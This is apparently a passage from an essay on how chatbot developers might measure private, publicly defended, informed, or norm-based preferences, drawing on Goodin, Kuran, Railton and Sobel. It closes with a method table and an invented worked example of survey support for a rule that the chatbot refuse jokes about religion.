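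Dworkin's remedy was to give people rights that block certain results, however many people want them. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued that this comes too late, because a government that counts a degrading preference has already disrespected the people whom the preference degrades, even if their rights later prevent any harm. He wanted to leave some preferences out of the count. Designers who removed gender from a vote on whom self-driving cars should save would be doing roughly this.

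### What people will defend in public

Surveys usually add up preferences that people already have, and Elster (1986) examined theories that treat politics the same way. But Goodin (1986) argued that people who make decisions together filter their own preferences first. A man who wants a new road because it would raise the value of his land can't expect that reason to persuade a village meeting. He has to find one that his neighbours could share, and if he can't, he may drop the idea.

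Goodin cites anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand. They found large differences between how villagers said they would vote on public works and how they did vote, and the community's interests counted for more as the discussion went on. He didn't conclude that the public view was the villagers' true one. In his account, people have several sets of preferences and use the one that suits their role. As citizens, for example, they vote for projects that won't bring benefits until long after they are dead, though they would rarely wait that long for a return on their own money.

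In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit used a similar argument to question the secret ballot. They thought people who had to answer for their votes would be more likely to vote in ways they could defend, but they accepted that bribery and intimidation could make open voting dangerous.

Speaking in public removes only the motives that the audience would condemn. Goodin admits that people who are cruel on principle would still say so. Many of Stocké's German respondents found unfavourable opinions about foreigners more respectable, so asking them in public could increase the hostility they express. People may also change the reasons they give without changing their votes. Goodin concedes that a parliament could ban racist speeches and still pass laws that disadvantage minorities.

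The economist Timur Kuran (*Private and Public Preferences*, 1990) argues that preference falsification, his term for expressing a view one doesn't hold because of social pressure, can sustain a norm nobody supports. Suppose all 100 employees of a company privately dislike a rule, but each will say so only after hearing ten others do it. Nobody goes first, so all 100 endorse the rule, and each takes the other 99 endorsements as sincere. If ten people did speak up, the other 90 would join them, and public support would fall from 100% to zero without anyone changing their mind. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the Communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed so suddenly in 1989.

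Goodin and Kuran both describe a gap between what people say and what they privately want, but Goodin's villagers might be glad of the pressure that causes it. A selfish man can approve of a norm that makes him argue for the common good, just as a smoker can wish that she didn't want cigarettes. Kuran's employees would get rid of their norm if they could. A developer could therefore ask people in confidence, so that nobody has to speak up first, whether they agree with the rule and whether they want the norm to exist.

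### What people would think if they knew more

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls gave special weight to what he called considered judgements, the moral judgements people make when they are calm and confident and have nothing to gain. He thought people should compare even these judgements with general principles and revise either until the two fit together.

Other philosophers went further and defined what is good for a person as what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) illustrates the appeal of this definition with an example in which his desire to see a man hanged would vanish if he learned that the man was the defence lawyer and not the accused.

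Richard Brandt thought that a desire was rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advised the professor to ask which job he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy.

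Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an idealized version of a person who knows everything about his own circumstances and reasons without error about how to achieve his ends. On his account, what is good for the actual person is what the idealized version would want him to want. For example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. His idealized version, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. A perfectly private survey would record that Lonnie wants milk, which would be a sincere answer but a poor guide to what is good for him.

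Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two have different needs. A+ has no use for more information, for instance, but A might.

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the informed person has to know what living each one would be like. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of his argument on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways she might find out. She could live one life after another and remember them all, but then she wouldn't experience the later lives as someone new to them would. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then she would have a series of verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to combine them. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, Sobel thought that the limits these accounts remove help shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

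Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubted that anyone could take a "birds-eye point of view" of all her possible lives. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer either. Rosati also asks why anyone should listen to such an adviser. Norlin compares the advice to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her loves it.

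Norlin replies that Rosati never proves that such an adviser is impossible, and that her arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything. They may not apply to an account that requires only what a person is able to know. Deliberative polls need no more than that, since nobody expects the teacher to live as a Sikh man before she answers. But with any standard short of full information, we again have to ask who chooses what goes into the briefing.

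Railton hoped that a large change in someone's beliefs might amount to a series of small ones, whose effects on her desires we could predict. He admitted that this approach works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he called "a big 'if'". The experiments on question order suggest that order sometimes does matter. He also pointed out that people's preferences tend to change when they reflect on them, so measuring a preference can alter it.

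David Enoch asked why these philosophers use informed desires, if desires are what make things good. We change the battery in a watch because the watch can show the wrong time. If the time depended on what the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that information helps a person understand the option she is judging. To find out someone's favourite ice cream, we might have her clean her palate between flavours, even though only her own taste makes a flavour her favourite. This defends asking for informed views, but it doesn't show that a single fully informed standpoint exists.

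Sobel adds that testers can compare ice creams without being guided by the answer anyone wants. Developers could apply the same principle by settling the contents of a briefing before anyone knows which way it shifts opinion. Several fair briefings might still produce different results, but developers couldn't choose among them based on which result they liked.

Railton's account is also hard to use for setting rules for everyone, because it is about what is good for an individual such as Lonnie. Railton accepts that some people's good may include things that others find repulsive, so a well-informed bigot might still want a bigoted chatbot. Rawls's considered judgements fit a chatbot's rules better, because they include judgements about how people should treat one another.

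### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should align an AI system with the norms appropriate to its role rather than with preferences. For a general-purpose chatbot, these are the norms of a good assistant. They argue that people with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these norms. On this view, raters are usually judging whether a response meets a standard such as harmlessness, not reporting what they would like as users, and their judgements are evidence of what that standard requires.

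This changes what counts as a biased rating. The raters who privately preferred a joke about religion but chose the refusal because it looked responsible may have been conscientiously applying a standard the developer had given them. In that case, they did their job, and their own taste in jokes was irrelevant. But if they were only guessing what would look good, their ratings are weak evidence of either their preferences or the right standard.

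The proposal works best for roles with settled norms. Nurses and judges have had a long time to develop theirs, but people still disagree about what a chatbot is for. PRISM's participants, for example, disagreed about whether it should seem human. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that developers usually train on preferences collected at a single point in time, while users and the world keep changing. Written norms would also go out of date unless developers revised them.

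The proposal doesn't avoid the choice between private, public and considered answers either. People might publicly accept a norm that they privately dislike, or agree to one without understanding its effects. The norm they agree on may also differ from the one they think exists. If the teacher and her colleagues all think everyone else is stricter than they are, a survey asking them what most people expect of a chatbot would record a norm that none of them supports.

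### Choosing a method to fit the target

| What the developer wants to know | Method | Main errors to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| What people privately want | Anonymous questions, list experiments or randomised response | Answers that people give for approval |
| What they will stand behind in public | Open endorsement, with reasons, in front of people the rule would affect | Fear, and support for norms that people would privately abolish |
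| What they would think after learning more | Balanced briefing and discussion, with a control group | One-sided information and pressure from the group |
| Which norms they can agree on for a chatbot | Negotiation over specific cases | Vague wording that hides disagreement |

A feature that spoils one method may be essential to another. OpenAI required participants to explain their rankings, which could distort their private preferences but is reasonable to ask of people publicly endorsing a rule. When players rejected low offers in order to teach an AI fairness, their choices were a poor measure of how they normally bargain, but perhaps a good measure of the norm they wanted to promote.

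For private views, Bursztyn and colleagues recommend choosing a technique according to why people misreport. If people could lose money or a job, researchers should protect their anonymity as strongly as possible. If they fear being judged, a list experiment may help. If they are protecting their self-image, researchers can ask about other people or word the question forgivingly, for example by first mentioning that many people enjoy jokes about religion. The advice on list experiments is stronger than the evidence supports, since they were less accurate than direct questions in both studies that checked them against individual records.

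Developers can use different targets for different decisions. When the teacher is choosing how a chatbot talks to her, her private preference is usually enough. If she wants it to refuse other people's requests, she owes them a reason. That favours using considered views that people are willing to defend openly, and running a confidential survey to check that they aren't upholding a norm most of them dislike.

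### A hypothetical rule with three levels of support

Suppose a developer is considering a rule that its chatbot must refuse to write jokes about religion. It asks 1,000 people directly, runs a list experiment with another 1,000, and holds a deliberative poll with 400. The figures are invented.

| Method | Support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| List experiment | 48% | 36% to 60% |
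| After deliberation | 55% | 49% to 61% |

(The last interval assumes groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.05 between the answers of people in the same group.)

If the developer wants to follow private values, it can't conclude from the 48% estimate that most people oppose the rule. If true support were 50%, more than a third of list experiments this size would produce an estimate of 48% or lower. The developer would need to survey about 38,000 people for a result of 48% to rule out an even split. It also can't be sure that people exaggerated their support when asked directly, because the 12-point gap has a confidence interval of about −1 to 25 points. Careless counting could have distorted the 48% as well.

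If the developer wants to know what people will publicly defend, the 60% is more useful. It shows that a majority will endorse the rule in a survey, but not that they would endorse it under their own names or explain it to a comedian whose request the chatbot had refused. If a much larger and more careful list experiment confirmed the 48%, the developer would have to consider Kuran's explanation, that social pressure was producing a public majority for a rule most people didn't want.

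If the developer is looking for considered values, 55% is the best estimate, but it doesn't establish a majority. It also doesn't show that discussion reduced support from 60%, because the 400 participants may have started at a different level of support. If 52% of them supported the rule beforehand and the control group didn't change, discussion raised support by 3 points. The developer also shouldn't treat 55% as a compromise between 60% and 48%, since the three methods measure different things.

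None of the results shows that people have agreed on a norm. Even in the highest result, 40% were opposed, so it would have fallen well short of the consensus Anthropic's experiment required.

Excluding people who answer "don't know" could change the result further. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people who answered the direct question said "don't know", and the developer left them out. The 60% would then come from 420 supporters and 280 opponents, so only 42% of the whole sample supported the rule. If the 300 formed views, support could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

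The list experiment has no "don't know" option, so its 48% includes people without a view. Suppose that they make up 30% of its sample too. If half of them counted the rule among the items they agreed with, support among people with views was

(0.48 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.47, or 47%

But if none of them counted it, support among people with views was

0.48/0.7 = 0.69, or 69%

In that case, people with views were *more* supportive in the list experiment than when asked directly, so social desirability bias appears to run in the opposite direction.

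The developer should choose its target, and the level of support it requires, before it sees any results. Otherwise it could cite the 60% to call the rule popular or the 48% to call it unpopular. If it requires a majority and has chosen private or considered values, it shouldn't treat these surveys as decisive, because the confidence intervals include 50%. It shouldn't treat even a clear result as decisive if plausible answers from people without a view could reverse that result, or if the rule would violate somebody's rights. The developer could collect more data, or let each user choose whether to allow such jokes. If it adopts the rule anyway, it should give its own reasons instead of saying that the public asked for it.
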